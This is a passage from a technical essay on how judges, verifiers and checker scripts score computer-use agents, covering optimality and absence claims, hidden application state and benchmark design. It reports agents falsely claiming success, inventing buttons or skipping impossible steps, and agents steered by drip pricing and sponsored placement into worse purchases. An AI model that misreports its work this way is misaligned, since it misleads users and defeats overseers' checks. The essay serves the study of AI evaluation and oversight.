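These ratios may make verification look easier than it is. Cui and colleagues capped the agent at 50 steps and the verifier at 30, so a few runs that reached the limit could raise the agent's average more than the verifier's. On the desktop, the verifier could also run shell commands and Python code, and one command may replace several clicks. Without those tools, it needed 19.7 steps, which brings the ratio to 0.69, nearly the same as on the phone. The step count also excludes the separate model call that summarised the agent's record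 before the verifier began.

### A fairer test

Balanced accuracy, or a similar measure, would have to replace the plain percentage. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* uses Cohen's kappa, which serves a similar purpose by rescaling agreement so that chance-level agreement scores zero. For VAGEN on Claude's desktop attempts, with script labels, kappa is about 0.65.

The test should also count all the resources each role uses, in the same units. For the judge, that includes reading the recording and any summary, taking any steps in the software, and keeping the software as the agent left it or restoring it to that state. Cui and colleagues note that restoring it from a saved virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage. They give figures for the verifier's images and output tokens but not for the agent's, so their comparison doesn't show whether judging cost less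 money. The total should also include human preparation, divided by the number of attempts it serves.

An average over all tasks would still hide how well a judge does on tasks that it could not do itself, which matters most to someone supervising a capable agent. Suppose a judge has a balanced accuracy of 95% on tasks that it could do itself and 60% on tasks that it could not. With equal numbers of each, and the same mix of successes and failures in both groups, its overall balanced accuracy is 77.5%. But a developer who wants to train an agent beyond the judge's own ability would be relying on the judge where its accuracy is 60%, which is not much better than guessing.

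To find this out, researchers would have to split the judge's verdicts by whether it could do the task itself. They could have the judging model try each task ten times as an agent, then separate the tasks it sometimes completes from those it never does. The model would then judge other agents' attempts, with both successes and failures in each group. If its balanced accuracy were about as high on the tasks it never completed as on the others, judging would be easier in the sense that the cheap-judge argument depends on. No study seems to have published this comparison for interface agents.

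The figures from Cui and colleagues come closest, because the same model made the failed attempts and judged them. Measured against the human labels, VAGEN rejected about 88% of those failures. But one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, and the set of tasks that Claude failed contains no successful attempts. A verifier that rejected every attempt at a difficult task would do just as well on that set, but it would also reject a stronger agent's correct attempts.

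## Facts, best choices and absences: which claims are easy to check

How hard an attempt is to judge depends partly on what the task asked the agent to establish. Suppose a user in London is planning a trip to Lisbon and gives a browsing agent four tasks:

- "Does this hotel have a pool?" The agent has to establish a fact.
- "Find the cheapest flight on 3 June." The answer is an optimality claim, a claim that nothing better exists.
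- "List every hotel in the old town that has a pool." The answer has to be complete.
- "Book me on the direct train from London to Lisbon." No such train runs, so the right answer is a claim of absence.

A flight is the cheapest if it exists at the stated price, which is a fact, and no other flight costs less, which is an absence. A complete list of hotels involves one fact for each hotel on it and the absence of any other hotel that qualifies. So three of the four tasks involve an absence, which is the hard part to check.

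Without help from the site, the four claims need very different certificates, meaning observations that settle whether a claim is true:

| Claim | What settles it as true | What settles it as false |
|---|---|---|
| This hotel has a pool | One page that shows the pool | A full list of facilities with no pool on it |
| This flight is the cheapest | The price of every flight | This flight's price and one lower price |
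| This list is complete and correct | A check of every hotel in the area | One hotel wrongly included or left out |
| There is no direct train | A check of every service | One direct train |

Checking even a simple fact requires the right page. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* quotes a human annotator who had judged an agent's search for a house cleaner. The user wanted weekly visits, and the annotator initially counted that requirement as met because the agent had selected a weekly filter on one site. But the agent recommended a cleaner from a different source, and nothing in the recording showed that this cleaner offered weekly visits, which one page about the cleaner would have confirmed or ruled out.

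### Two hundred flights

Suppose 200 flights go to Lisbon that day, each with its price on its own page, in no useful order. The agent reports that one at £140 is the cheapest. A judge reads that page and 198 others and finds nothing lower. It still can't tell whether the claim is true, because the last page could show £139 or £141. The same problem arises with any page the judge skips, so confirming the minimum of $n$ unsorted prices takes $n$ readings.

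Finding the minimum also takes $n$ readings. The judge doesn't have to enter the passenger's details, but it has to read as much as the agent did.

Rejecting a wrong answer can be much quicker, since one lower price is enough. If $k$ of the other 199 flights are cheaper and the judge opens them in random order, it finds a cheaper one after $200/(k+1)$ pages on average, which is 100 pages if one flight is cheaper and 20 if nine are. Sometimes the recording already shows a counterexample. In another case from the same annotator, an agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, and the annotator was inclined to trust the result, but the model judge found a cheaper listing still visible among the filtered results.

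A judge that can't open all of the other 199 flights might open a random sample. If only one of them is cheaper, a sample of 40 has a 40/199 chance of including it, or about 20%. The chance of finding at least one cheaper flight rises to 68% if five are cheaper and 90% if ten are. To have a 95% chance of finding a single cheaper flight, the judge would have to open 190.

If the judge reads prices correctly, sampling never makes it reject a right answer, so its only errors are false successes. Suppose an agent picks the cheapest flight half the time and the second cheapest otherwise. A judge that samples 40 flights, a fifth of the list, accepts all of the agent's successes and about 80% of its failures. The judge's balanced accuracy is 60% and its precision is 56%, against 50% precision for accepting everything, so the developer gets very little information from it.

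### Sorting, rereading and reading the database

Most travel sites can sort by price, which cuts the check to one page. If the £140 flight is at the top of a correctly sorted list of all 200, the judge doesn't need to open the others. The sorted list is a short certificate that the site computes, like the order page for *Middlemarch*. It is reliable only if the site sorts correctly and the list covers every offer and every condition in the instruction.

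The sort can easily leave out one of the task's conditions. If the user needs to take a suitcase, for example, the flight with the lowest listed fare may not have the lowest total price. If extras only ever add to the price, the judge can still use the list. It has to open every flight whose listed fare is below the agent's total, but it can ignore the rest because they already cost at least as much without the suitcase. If 30 fares are below £140, the check takes about 30 readings, which is far fewer than 200 but many more than one.

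Shops use this kind of pricing deliberately. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces to test whether agents still make the best purchase when a shop has reasons to favour a different one. In one technique, drip pricing, the search results showed the true price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's page. When this was the only sales technique used, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 attempts where another product was better. The experiment tested agents, but a judge that relied on the results page would have the same misleading evidence.

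The site may also not have every offer. *WebMall* and its follow-up work use tasks that span several shops. Of the 91 tasks grouped in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), 26 involve finding the cheapest product, such as a white Xbox with at least 512 GB of disk space. A judge would have to look at the top of each shop's sorted list and work out which items are the right product, since a cheap accessory can come first. Comparison sites can miss offers too. *Improving Comparison Shopping Agents' Competence through Selective Price Disclosure* (2016) collected prices for ten products from five such sites, and no site consistently had the most. The site with the most prices for a printer, 28, had only ten for a television, for which another site had 15.

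A judge can also reread the pages that the agent opened without having to navigate to them. If the agent opened 60 of the 200 flights, the judge can confirm from the recording that the agent read the prices correctly and chose the lowest of the 60, but the recording has no prices for the other 140. If the agent opened the flights in random order, the cheapest of the 200 has only a 30% chance of being among those 60.

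Even rereading a recording takes computation. The judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* makes one model call per screenshot to identify the requirements that screenshot is relevant to, and more calls after that. A typical recording of 47 screenshots took about 65 calls, so one with 200 flight pages would take more than 200.

The recording does show how much the agent left out. Sun and colleagues' benchmark for model judges requires even a correct answer to come from the software. By that standard, an agent that opened only 60 of 200 unsorted flights and called one the cheapest has arguably failed, even if none of the other 140 is cheaper. The judge then has to decide whether the agent had grounds for its claim, and it can often do so from the recording alone. But it will reject some agents that picked the right flight by luck.

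All these counts assume that the verifier must open a page for each reading. A verifier with privileged access, which means it can read files, databases or internals that an ordinary user cannot see, still needs $n$ prices, but a program can read thousands of them almost instantly. Li and colleagues used such access to score attempts in their marketplaces. Each task in their hardest set involves 2,112 products across 88 pages of results. They used a program to check every task against the full catalogue and confirm that exactly one product was best, so scoring an attempt only requires comparing the purchase with that product. They could do this because they had built the shops, whereas nobody outside an airline can run the same query on its fares.

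Li and colleagues also built each task so that one product is best on every preference. Their requests can combine two preferences, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and in an ordinary shop the lightest laptop may not have the longest-lasting battery. Even reading every page wouldn't then show which laptop is best, because the user never said how to trade weight off against battery life.

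### Questions chosen because they are easy to check

Benchmark designers can also use only questions whose answers can be confirmed with a small amount of evidence. The best-known example is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which Wei uses to illustrate the asymmetry. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science and entertainment. People wrote the questions to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify, and confirmed that the models then available could not answer them. Question writers for *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, must follow the same rule, and each question must have a single short answer that stays the same over time.

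Scoring then means comparing the agent's answer with the stored one. This is reliable only if no other answer fits, which is an absence claim. A question writer who picks an obscure novel and lists several odd details about it can easily confirm that the novel matches, but confirming that no other novel does would take the kind of exhaustive search that the format is supposed to avoid. If a second novel matches, an agent that finds it has answered correctly but is marked wrong. Adding conditions makes a second match less likely but doesn't rule it out.

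*Mind2Web 2* (2025) makes a different criticism of BrowseComp, that questions chosen for easy verification are systematically unlike what users ask. Its own 130 tasks have longer answers, some of which change over time, and it scores them with what it calls an agent as a judge. This is a separate evaluation script for each task, which calls a language model to extract claims from the answer and check them against the web pages the answer cites.

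The script arranges these checks as a tree. For a request for five pieces of furniture within a budget, one branch checks the budget and others check each item. Every check at the end of a branch returns 0 or 1, and the scores combine upwards. If $K$ is the set of critical checks directly below a point $v$ and $N$ the set of non-critical ones, the score at $v$ is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(u) < 1 \text{ for any } u \in K \\ \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{u \in N} s(u) & \text{otherwise, if } N \text{ is not empty} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

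The budget check is critical, so exceeding the budget brings the whole score to 0, while one wrong wardrobe only lowers the average. The trees have 50 points on average, and the largest has 603.

The tasks seem easier to check than to perform. People who tried 30 of them opened an average of 110 web pages per task, while a tree contains an average of 34 end checks, each concerning at most one page. In mid-2025, the best system tested, OpenAI's Deep Research, fully completed 28% of the tasks. People fully completed 54% of the 30 they tried.

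The judges were also very accurate. An evaluator repeated 720 end checks on 30 answers and disagreed with the judge on 35. On review, the evaluator had been wrong in 27 of these cases and the judge in seven, and in the other the agent's two sources gave different years. *Mind2Web 2* reports this as 99% correctness. That figure is for single checks, but a task succeeds only if all the necessary checks pass. If each answer had 34 checks and errors were independent at that rate, about 28% of answers would have at least one wrong check, though not every error would change the final verdict. The review also couldn't find mistakes that the judge and the evaluator had both made.

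Two features of the design limit what the result means for a cheap judge. First, people spent at least 1,000 hours preparing the tasks and scripts, or nearly eight hours per task. The second is the choice of tasks. The instructions for task writers advise against words like "cheapest", "list all" and "top-k" unless a fixed set of pages or a known answer makes the claim verifiable. They also exclude answers that change within a very short time, such as exchange rates. The 99% therefore applies mostly to facts that a single page can support. It is good evidence that a model can check those facts reliably, but weak evidence that it can check claims such as which flight is cheapest.

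### Complete lists

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers a kind of question that *Mind2Web 2* mostly leaves out. In many of its 900 prompts, which span 17 fields, the user wants every item that meets some conditions. In one, the user wants all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

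Naming the source makes this much easier to check. A judge with the World Bank's tables can check every country in turn. Gupta and colleagues give "Identify all clinical trials for mRNA vaccines initiated in 2024" as an example of what users want. Unless a single register covers every trial, the judge has no complete list to check that answer against. They describe the agent's difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist", and a judge without a reference list has the same difficulty.

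Gupta and colleagues therefore had people do the searching in advance. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. The team then compared the results and either resolved any differences or discarded the prompt as ambiguous. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can then do the scoring because it only has to match the agent's items with those on the reference list.

Four people can still miss the same obscure item, especially if they all use the same search engine. An agent that finds it will then lose marks for an extra answer. Ecologists have a method that could help, which they use to estimate how many animals they have missed. If two independent searches find 40 items each and have 32 in common, the second search found 80% of the first search's items. Its 40 items are therefore probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 50. Together the searches found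 48 different items, so around two are missing. Searches that tend to miss the same things would overlap more and make the list look more complete than it is. The estimate also requires a second search, so the judge again does about as much work as the agent.

The scores show how much harder it is to produce a complete list than a mostly correct one. In January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent produced exactly the right set for 66.1% of the prompts. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its items that were right with the share of the right items that it found, was 81.9%. If a question has ten right answers and an agent lists nine of them and nothing else, its F1 is about 95%, but the claim that its list is complete is false. In about 10% of its responses, the Gemini agent listed every right answer but also included some wrong ones.

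Literature searches seem to be harder still. In *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares agents' searches with the papers that experts cited, the best agent found 20.9% of those papers. In a later test, newer agents found at most 25.1%. The increase came mainly from listing more papers, and precision fell. But an expert's citations aren't a complete list of relevant papers, so a paper that the agent found and the expert didn't cite may be a mistake or one that the expert overlooked.

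### When the right answer is that there is none

An agent asked to find a direct train from London to Lisbon should report that there isn't one. The desktop benchmark OSWorld includes some infeasible tasks like this, which an agent passes by declaring that it can't do them. A script can check for the declaration instantly, but it's hard to establish beforehand that the task is impossible. The declaration also doesn't show whether the agent investigated or just gave up. If 10% of tasks were infeasible, an agent that refused every task would score 10%.

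It is especially hard to establish that software lacks a feature. Flights can be counted, but a setting might be anywhere in an application. If every screen offers 20 things to click, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five clicks. Many lead to the same place, and a help page may state that the feature doesn't exist, but a judge that has only tried a few menus can't rule the feature out.

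*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) turns feasible tasks into infeasible ones. It starts with tasks that give the agent a fixed set of tools, runs several agents on each, and keeps the successful attempts. It then removes the tools that every successful attempt used. The claim that the task is now impossible still rests on a sample of attempts. If one in ten successful attempts avoided a particular tool, ten independent successes would all use it about 35% of the time. Removing that tool would then make the task look impossible, even though it could still be done without it.

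Agents often fail to report that a task is impossible, even when they have the option. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tested agents built on models from 2025 or earlier, giving them goals that were clearly unachievable and a way to say so. The agents frequently continued anyway, inventing buttons, filling in the wrong fields, skipping the impossible step or claiming success. A judge that knows the task is impossible can easily reject a false claim of success, but one that doesn't know may look for evidence of success, and not finding any proves little.

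Verifiers also differ on how to score an agent's honest report that something isn't there. OSWorld treats it as a success if the task is infeasible. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives separate verdicts on how well the agent worked and on whether the user got what they wanted. It counts a discontinued product, or a search with no matching results, as outside the agent's control, so the agent can get full marks for its work even though the attempt fails on the outcome. But it penalises an agent for giving up after a single failed attempt. To apply that rule, the judge has to decide how much searching would have been enough, just as the agent had to.

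### Is a good-enough answer good enough?

One reply is that people rarely need the best option. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight will usually be happy with one that costs a few pounds more, and would not want to wait while an agent opens 200 pages. Economists use the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If that is what the user wants, the judge can verify the weaker claim that the option is good enough.

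Weaker claims can take much less work to check. The sample of 40 flights would probably miss a cheaper flight if there were only one. But if 13 or more of the others were cheaper, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A judge can therefore be fairly confident after reading 40 flights that the agent's choice is among the cheapest 13 of the 200. The user could still overpay by a lot, since one of the 12 flights that might be cheaper could cost half as much.

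Small differences in rank can matter. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), one model searched for a gel moisturiser and bought the first plausible result for $19.99. Others looked at five options and found a suitable one for $13.45. A judge that only checks whether the moisturiser is appropriate would pass both purchases, even though the first cost almost 50% more.

Li and colleagues show that a seller can exploit an agent that stops searching early. On their hardest set, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts when the shop used no sales techniques. When the shop used them, the model stopped on the first of 88 pages in all 50 attempts and bought a product that met the user's stated requirements but was not the best. A verifier that checked only those requirements would have passed all 50 purchases.

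Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample. It becomes a weakness when someone else decides which results come first. In a separate test, they moved one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Purchases of it rose from none to 48 in 60 attempts.

Using good-enough verdicts as rewards would make this worse. An agent that buys the first acceptable product gets the same reward as one that looks through the catalogue, and gets it sooner. If training discounts later rewards even slightly, it would then favour stopping early. Current agents can search thoroughly, though. Li and colleagues had the same model write down the user's criteria before browsing and gave it a tool for justifying, before it paid, that it had searched enough. It then bought the best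 product in 80% of attempts on the hardest set, although there were only 15 attempts. The method took roughly 2.3 times as many steps as the ordinary setup, and a good-enough reward would give the agent no reason to take the extra ones.

A user who doesn't need the cheapest flight can ask for one under £150, which is a fact that a judge can check on one page. The agent can also limit its claim and report that £140 was the lowest of the 60 fares it opened, which a judge can check against the recording. In both cases the judge has less to verify and doesn't have to accept a false claim as true. But to set a price limit, the user has to know what a reasonable price is, and they may have asked for the cheapest flight because they didn't know.

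## Application state that the screen does not show

A judge of the Lisbon trip could find every fare and hotel on some page, but other tasks change something that never appears in the recording. Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery date in a contract to 3 June and save it. The agent opens the document, types the new date, presses the keys for saving and reports that it has finished. The last screenshot shows the contract with the new date. If the save worked, the file on the disk has the new date too, but if the disk was full and the program gave no visible warning, the file still has the old one.

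### Two end states, one recording

Hidden state decides the verdict on an attempt when two end states, $s_1$ and $s_0$, could both have left the same trajectory $\tau$, and one is a success and the other a failure:

$$r^*(g, \tau, s_1) = 1, \qquad r^*(g, \tau, s_0) = 0$$

The definition concerns the whole trajectory, not just the last screenshot. A spreadsheet cell shows the same total whether it contains a formula or a typed number (*StateAct*, 2026). If the user asked for a formula, the last screenshot can't show whether the agent entered one, but the agent's recorded keystrokes usually can. More state is therefore hidden from a judge that receives only the screenshot. The keystrokes show only what the agent attempted, though. In the contract example, they include the save command whether or not it worked.

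Attempts with identical recordings can end differently because their starting states may differ in ways that no screenshot shows, such as a full disk. Timing or the network can also change the result. Still, computers mostly do the same thing when given the same input. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) models the software as mostly deterministic. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, replayed 327 recorded desktop attempts three times each and dropped only six because their end states varied. So a judge that could restore the original machine and repeat the actions would usually recover the hidden state. But it would no longer be working from the recording alone, and nobody can restore a live shop to the way it was before an order.

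### Six kinds of hidden state

Unsaved edits are the simplest kind of hidden state. In one case from Shi and colleagues, an agent had to add the addresses of students with unpaid tuition to a draft in the email program Thunderbird. All four addresses were in the window, but Thunderbird had failed to save the draft. It displayed an error message, but without that message the window would have looked the same as after a successful save. Their verifier passed the attempt anyway, because the user had asked only for the addresses to be filled in. The screen can also show old data after a file has changed. Another agent updated a spreadsheet with a typed command, and the open window kept showing the old values. A judge that saw only screenshots marked this as a failure, although the file was correct.

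Programs also store settings in places that the agent may never display. One task was to disable the Presenter Console, a feature of the presentation program LibreOffice Impress. The recording did not show the relevant option, according to Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*. (Their verifier has the same name as the one by Sun and colleagues but is a separate system.)

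Cui and colleagues list background processes as another part of the state that screenshots miss. If a user asks an agent to stop a backup program, for example, closing its window may leave the backup running.

Some effects occur on another account or server. The DoorDash order described earlier looked complete in the browser, but the restaurant would have received nothing.

Effects can also be delayed. A user complained to an agent that Chrome opened funbrain.com at every launch. Shi and colleagues report that the settings page looked the same before and after the agent removed the site from the browser's configuration. The difference would appear only the next time Chrome started.

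The last kind is unrequested side effects. An agent that had to record one video on a phone recorded three, and Sun and colleagues found the extra clips by reading the phone's media store. Both a model that judged the final screenshot and an automatically generated script with full access to the phone had accepted the attempt, so access alone was not enough. To catch extra clips, a verifier has to count the new ones, which requires a record of what was on the phone beforehand. Sun and colleagues therefore record the state of the apps' storage before each attempt. They also tell their verifier not to add requirements about settings that the instruction never mentions, and Shi and colleagues give theirs a similar rule. These rules prevent unfair rejections, but they also mean that an agent could change an unrelated setting without either verifier looking for it.

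Hidden state seems to be common on the desktop. Of the 321 attempts that Shi and colleagues kept for their benchmark, 192 require inspecting an output file, 89 require inspecting a stored setting or something similar, and only 40 can typically be judged from the screen. They chose tasks that stress this problem, so hidden state may be less common elsewhere. A recording can still be informative when it isn't conclusive. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, judged 78.5% of the 321 attempts correctly after seeing only the first and last screenshots.

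### The limit on any judge without further access

Take all the attempts that left one particular recording, and let $q$ be the share of them that succeeded. The judge has the same evidence every time, so the most it can do is accept with some fixed probability $a$. It errs when it accepts a failure or rejects a success:

$$\text{error}(a) = a(1-q) + (1-a)q$$

The error rate is linear in $a$, so it is lowest at one of the endpoints. Always accepting gives an error rate of $1-q$, and always rejecting gives $q$. The best verdict is therefore wrong at least $\min(q, 1-q)$ of the time.

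Suppose 100 attempts leave identical "edited document" recordings, and the agent saved the file in 70 of them. A judge makes 30 errors if it accepts them all, 70 if it rejects them all, and 42 on average if it accepts 70% at random to match the true rate. No model, however capable, can expect fewer than 30 errors. For a judge that accepts everything, all 30 errors are false successes. Its precision is 70%, the same as the agent's success rate, so the generation–verification gap for these attempts is zero.

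An overall score can conceal this limit. If such recordings make up a tenth of all attempts and the judge is perfect on the rest, its accuracy is 97%, even though it cannot tell whether the agent saved its work. The limit also depends on how often the agent saves. If the agent starts saving 95% of the time, the minimum error on these recordings falls from 30% to 5% without any improvement in the judge.

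New evidence lowers the minimum number of errors by splitting the group. Suppose the title bar shows a small "modified" mark in 20 of the 30 failures and in none of the successes. A judge that notices the mark rejects those 20 and accepts the other 80, of which 70 succeeded, so it makes 10 errors. If the judge can open the saved file, it finds the new date in all 70 successes and the old date in all 30 failures, and the minimum drops to zero.

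A judge can also decline to give a verdict, which avoids the error but leaves the developer without a reward. Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens when a verifier can use the live software. On phone tasks, their verifier reached a verdict on 45% of attempts when it could use only the interface, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three of the 41 failed attempts in both cases. So some state is hard to see even on the live screen, at least within the number of checks they allowed.

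### Evidence that is present but overlooked

Judges also get many recordings wrong even though the screen shows the evidence they need. Sun and colleagues describe a long desktop recording that ends with a finished export. Every judge they compared passed it, but a preview in one of the screenshots showed the text at the top of the image instead of in the centre, where the user wanted it. In a phone recording, the agent recommended a park, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one, and two of the three judges missed it. A more careful judge could have reached the right verdict from either recording.

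Running different models on the same recordings gives some idea of how much a better judge can recover from them. On the hard subset of the OSReward recordings, a judge that makes a single model call had a balanced accuracy of 65.2% with Gemini 3 Flash and 69.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic. The gain came from evidence that the weaker model had missed or from better guesses about what usually happens, and the remaining errors could be of either kind. This judge also gets only the last five screenshots by default, so it cannot see earlier ones, even though the recording contains them. Giving it more screenshots raised its accuracy on the hard subset.

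Wang and colleagues tested the other remedy, which is to keep the judge but let it inspect the software. Their trained judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 74.1% of OSWorld attempts without opening the software, and on 82.0% when it could request up to two rounds of inspection. Some of that gain may also come from earlier screenshots, because the judge's input included only the most recent ones.

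### A short lookup or a second search

When the evidence really is hidden, the cost of verifying depends mostly on the cost of finding it. Say the agent needs $f$ steps to find the right place in the software and $c$ steps to make the change, while the judge needs $f'$ steps to find the place and $r$ steps to read the result:

$$\text{agent: } f + c \qquad\qquad \text{judge: } f' + r$$

Reading is usually quick. For the *Middlemarch* order, $f'$ is also tiny because every judge knows to open the order page.

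For the Presenter Console setting, $f'$ varied with what the judge's request specified. When the request named the option's menu (Tools, then Options), the model operating the software confirmed the result in two steps. When it named only the condition to check, the same model took nine steps and never found the option.

Sometimes the judge has to repeat nearly all of the agent's exploration. Suppose a user with 12 browser profiles wants notifications off in every one. The agent opens 12 settings pages and clicks 12 switches. The judge has to open the same 12 pages and skips only the clicks. A script could read all 12 profiles at once, if its author knew where the browser stores them.

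Checking the Chrome repair was closer to a second search. The verifier built by Shi and colleagues looked in a folder that didn't exist, found the right one, and read the browser's preferences. It then checked system policies and desktop shortcuts, which could also have opened the site, and searched all these places for "funbrain". This took eight commands because the verifier had to confirm that nothing on the computer would still open the page. Restarting Chrome would have tested this more directly, but it would also have changed the state the verifier was inspecting.

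Long searches like this seem to be the exception. With GPT-5.5, the verifier averaged 3.3 steps per attempt. It used a median of 14,900 tokens and a mean of 59,500, which suggests that most checks were short and a few were very long. But 83% of its tool calls were shell commands, which can read a stored setting without opening menus. With Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, half of the calls were clicks and other actions on the interface, and the average rose to 8.2 steps. This suggests that a short lookup can become a longer search without privileged access.

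### Does the verifier know where to look?

Verification may still take little effort, partly because the agent has already explored the interface. Its recording shows which menus it opened, so the verifier can go straight to the right one. This worked for the "Do Not Disturb" switch, although the verifier by Cui and colleagues opened the power menu by mistake before it found the right panel.

The recording helps the verifier only if the agent went to the right place. If the agent turned off notifications in the wrong browser profile, a verifier that follows the same path finds them off and accepts the attempt. To notice the mistake, it has to discover that there is another profile, which the agent failed to do. The verifier therefore loses its advantage when the agent misunderstood the software, and developers particularly need a correct verdict in those cases.

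A verifier also learns very little from failing to find a setting, whereas an agent that can't find it has failed its task. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 had higher precision but much lower recall when it was restricted to the interface than when it judged from two screenshots. Their explanation is that unreliable exploration can lead a verifier to treat missing evidence as proof of failure.

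Wang and colleagues argue more generally that the value of a check "is revealed by executing it, not by reading the task". Their main evidence is that untrained judges, from a model with 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, all agreed with the benchmarks' scripts on 68% to 70% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. The average understates how much size helped on OSWorld's desktop tasks, where GPT-5.4 reached 81.9% and the small model 73.7%. On phone tasks, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the small model, at 64.0% against 73.5%. After training, the small model matched GPT-5.4 on the desktop and scored 77.5% on the phone. So a large model may already contain knowledge of familiar desktop software, but that knowledge doesn't carry over everywhere.

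More direct evidence comes from 33 OSWorld attempts that could not be judged from their recordings alone. When GPT-5.4 chose what to check in the software, 47.6% of the resulting actions targeted relevant evidence. With the trained judge, the share rose to 61.9%, but over a fifth of the actions still led to dead ends. These figures suggest that verifiers do not always look in the right place.

A verifier can, however, record where a program stores a setting and reuse that location. Cui and colleagues made 16 attempts at each training task, so such a verifier would have to search once instead of 16 times. It would still have to search again in each unfamiliar program. On ScienceBoard's scientific software, Sun and colleagues found that automatically generated scripts could query the wrong locations, and these scripts accepted 21.7% of failed attempts. Their own verifier, which inspects the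 software before deciding what to check, accepted 5.4%, but it reached a verdict on only 70% of attempts.

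## Checker scripts that read the application's internals

With a checker script, a person searches for the hidden state in advance. The author finds out where Chrome keeps its cookies, or which database on a phone holds the text messages, and writes that location into the script. After that, each verdict takes almost no work. Most of these scripts compute something of the form

$$\tilde{r}(s) = m\big(\phi(s), v\big)$$

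where $s$ is the end state, $\phi$ fetches one piece of it, $v$ is the value the author expects to find there, and $m$ compares the two. For the contract with the new delivery date, $\phi$ would read the date from the saved file, $v$ would be 3 June, and $m$ would test whether they match. An attempt that never saved the file fails this test, even if its last screenshot looks perfect.

### How three benchmarks do it

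Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, describe how their desktop benchmark scores its 369 tasks. One script checks whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, the small records that a website stores in the browser. The scoring follows the same steps for every task:

1. The system starts a virtual machine from a saved snapshot, downloads any files the task needs and opens the right programs.
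2. The agent works until it declares the task finished or infeasible, or runs out of steps.
3. Post-processing commands make the result readable, for instance by saving an open file or reopening a program.
4. A "getter" function fetches the evidence, which in this case is Chrome's cookie data.
5. An evaluator function compares the evidence with what the author expects and returns a score between 0 and 1.

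Some programs' data is hard to extract. Xie and colleagues had to open a debugging channel into Chrome, write extensions for the code editor VS Code, and sometimes use reverse-engineering tools, for example to decrypt Thunderbird's account information.

The third step can affect the verdict. If post-processing saves the open document, the script passes an agent that changed the date in the contract but did not save it. That is fair if the user only wanted the edit, but wrong if the instruction included saving.

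*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach to 116 phone tasks in 20 apps. Its scripts use the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives complete access to the phone's files, settings and app databases. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) therefore classes these checks as privileged. Many apps keep their data in SQLite, a common database format, so a script can check whether the right row has appeared or disappeared. Where reading the stored state is impractical, the script checks the elements on the screen. For example, it checks the screen when the task is to set a timer without starting it, so an agent that sets the timer and then returns to the home screen would presumably fail.

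For web tasks, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online store. Their 812 tasks need different kinds of check, which *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that adopted the same method, sets out:

- If the user asked a question, the script compares the agent's answer with a stored one.
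- If the user wanted to reach a certain page, it compares the address of the final page with the expected address.
- If the user wanted something changed, it extracts particular elements from the page after the agent's actions and compares their content with the expected content.

The answer check has three versions. The strictest requires the agent's text to match the stored answer exactly, and a looser one requires only that the text contain the stored answer. The loosest uses a language model to decide whether the two mean the same thing, so that "2h58min" matches "2 hour 58 minutes". This last version makes the checker script depend on a model's judgement, but comparing two short texts is much easier than judging a trajectory.

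### One checker from start to finish

In one AndroidWorld task, the agent has to create a note with a given name and text in Markor, a note-taking app, and then send the whole text to a given phone number. Rawles and colleagues give the check as a single expression:

```
(file_exists(file_name, content=text)
  + message_exists(phone_number, message)) / 2.0
```

Before the attempt, the benchmark picks the name, text and number at random. Suppose it picks "shopping", "Milk, eggs, bread" and 555-0142. It also sets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 and runs the task's setup code, which for some tasks clears old entries from the app's database. The agent then opens Markor, writes the note and sends the text.

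When the agent stops, the first function looks in the phone's storage for a file called "shopping" with the right text. The second looks in the messaging database for a message to 555-0142 with the same text. Each returns 1 or 0. The agent scores 1 if both the file and the message exist, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 otherwise.

The expression doesn't depend on how the agent sent the text, so the agent could use Markor's share button or retype the shopping list in the messaging app. The expression also doesn't check anything else the agent did, so an agent that texted the list to a second number as well would still get full marks.

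Because the name, text and number are variables, one expression can check any number of versions of this task. Rawles and colleagues also reuse the file check for file managers and media players, which often store things in the same way. So a good checker can be quite easy to extend, but only to tasks that leave the same kind of evidence. However, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* points out that AndroidWorld does not automatically test whether every combination of random values makes a sensible and feasible task.

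### The work moves to the author

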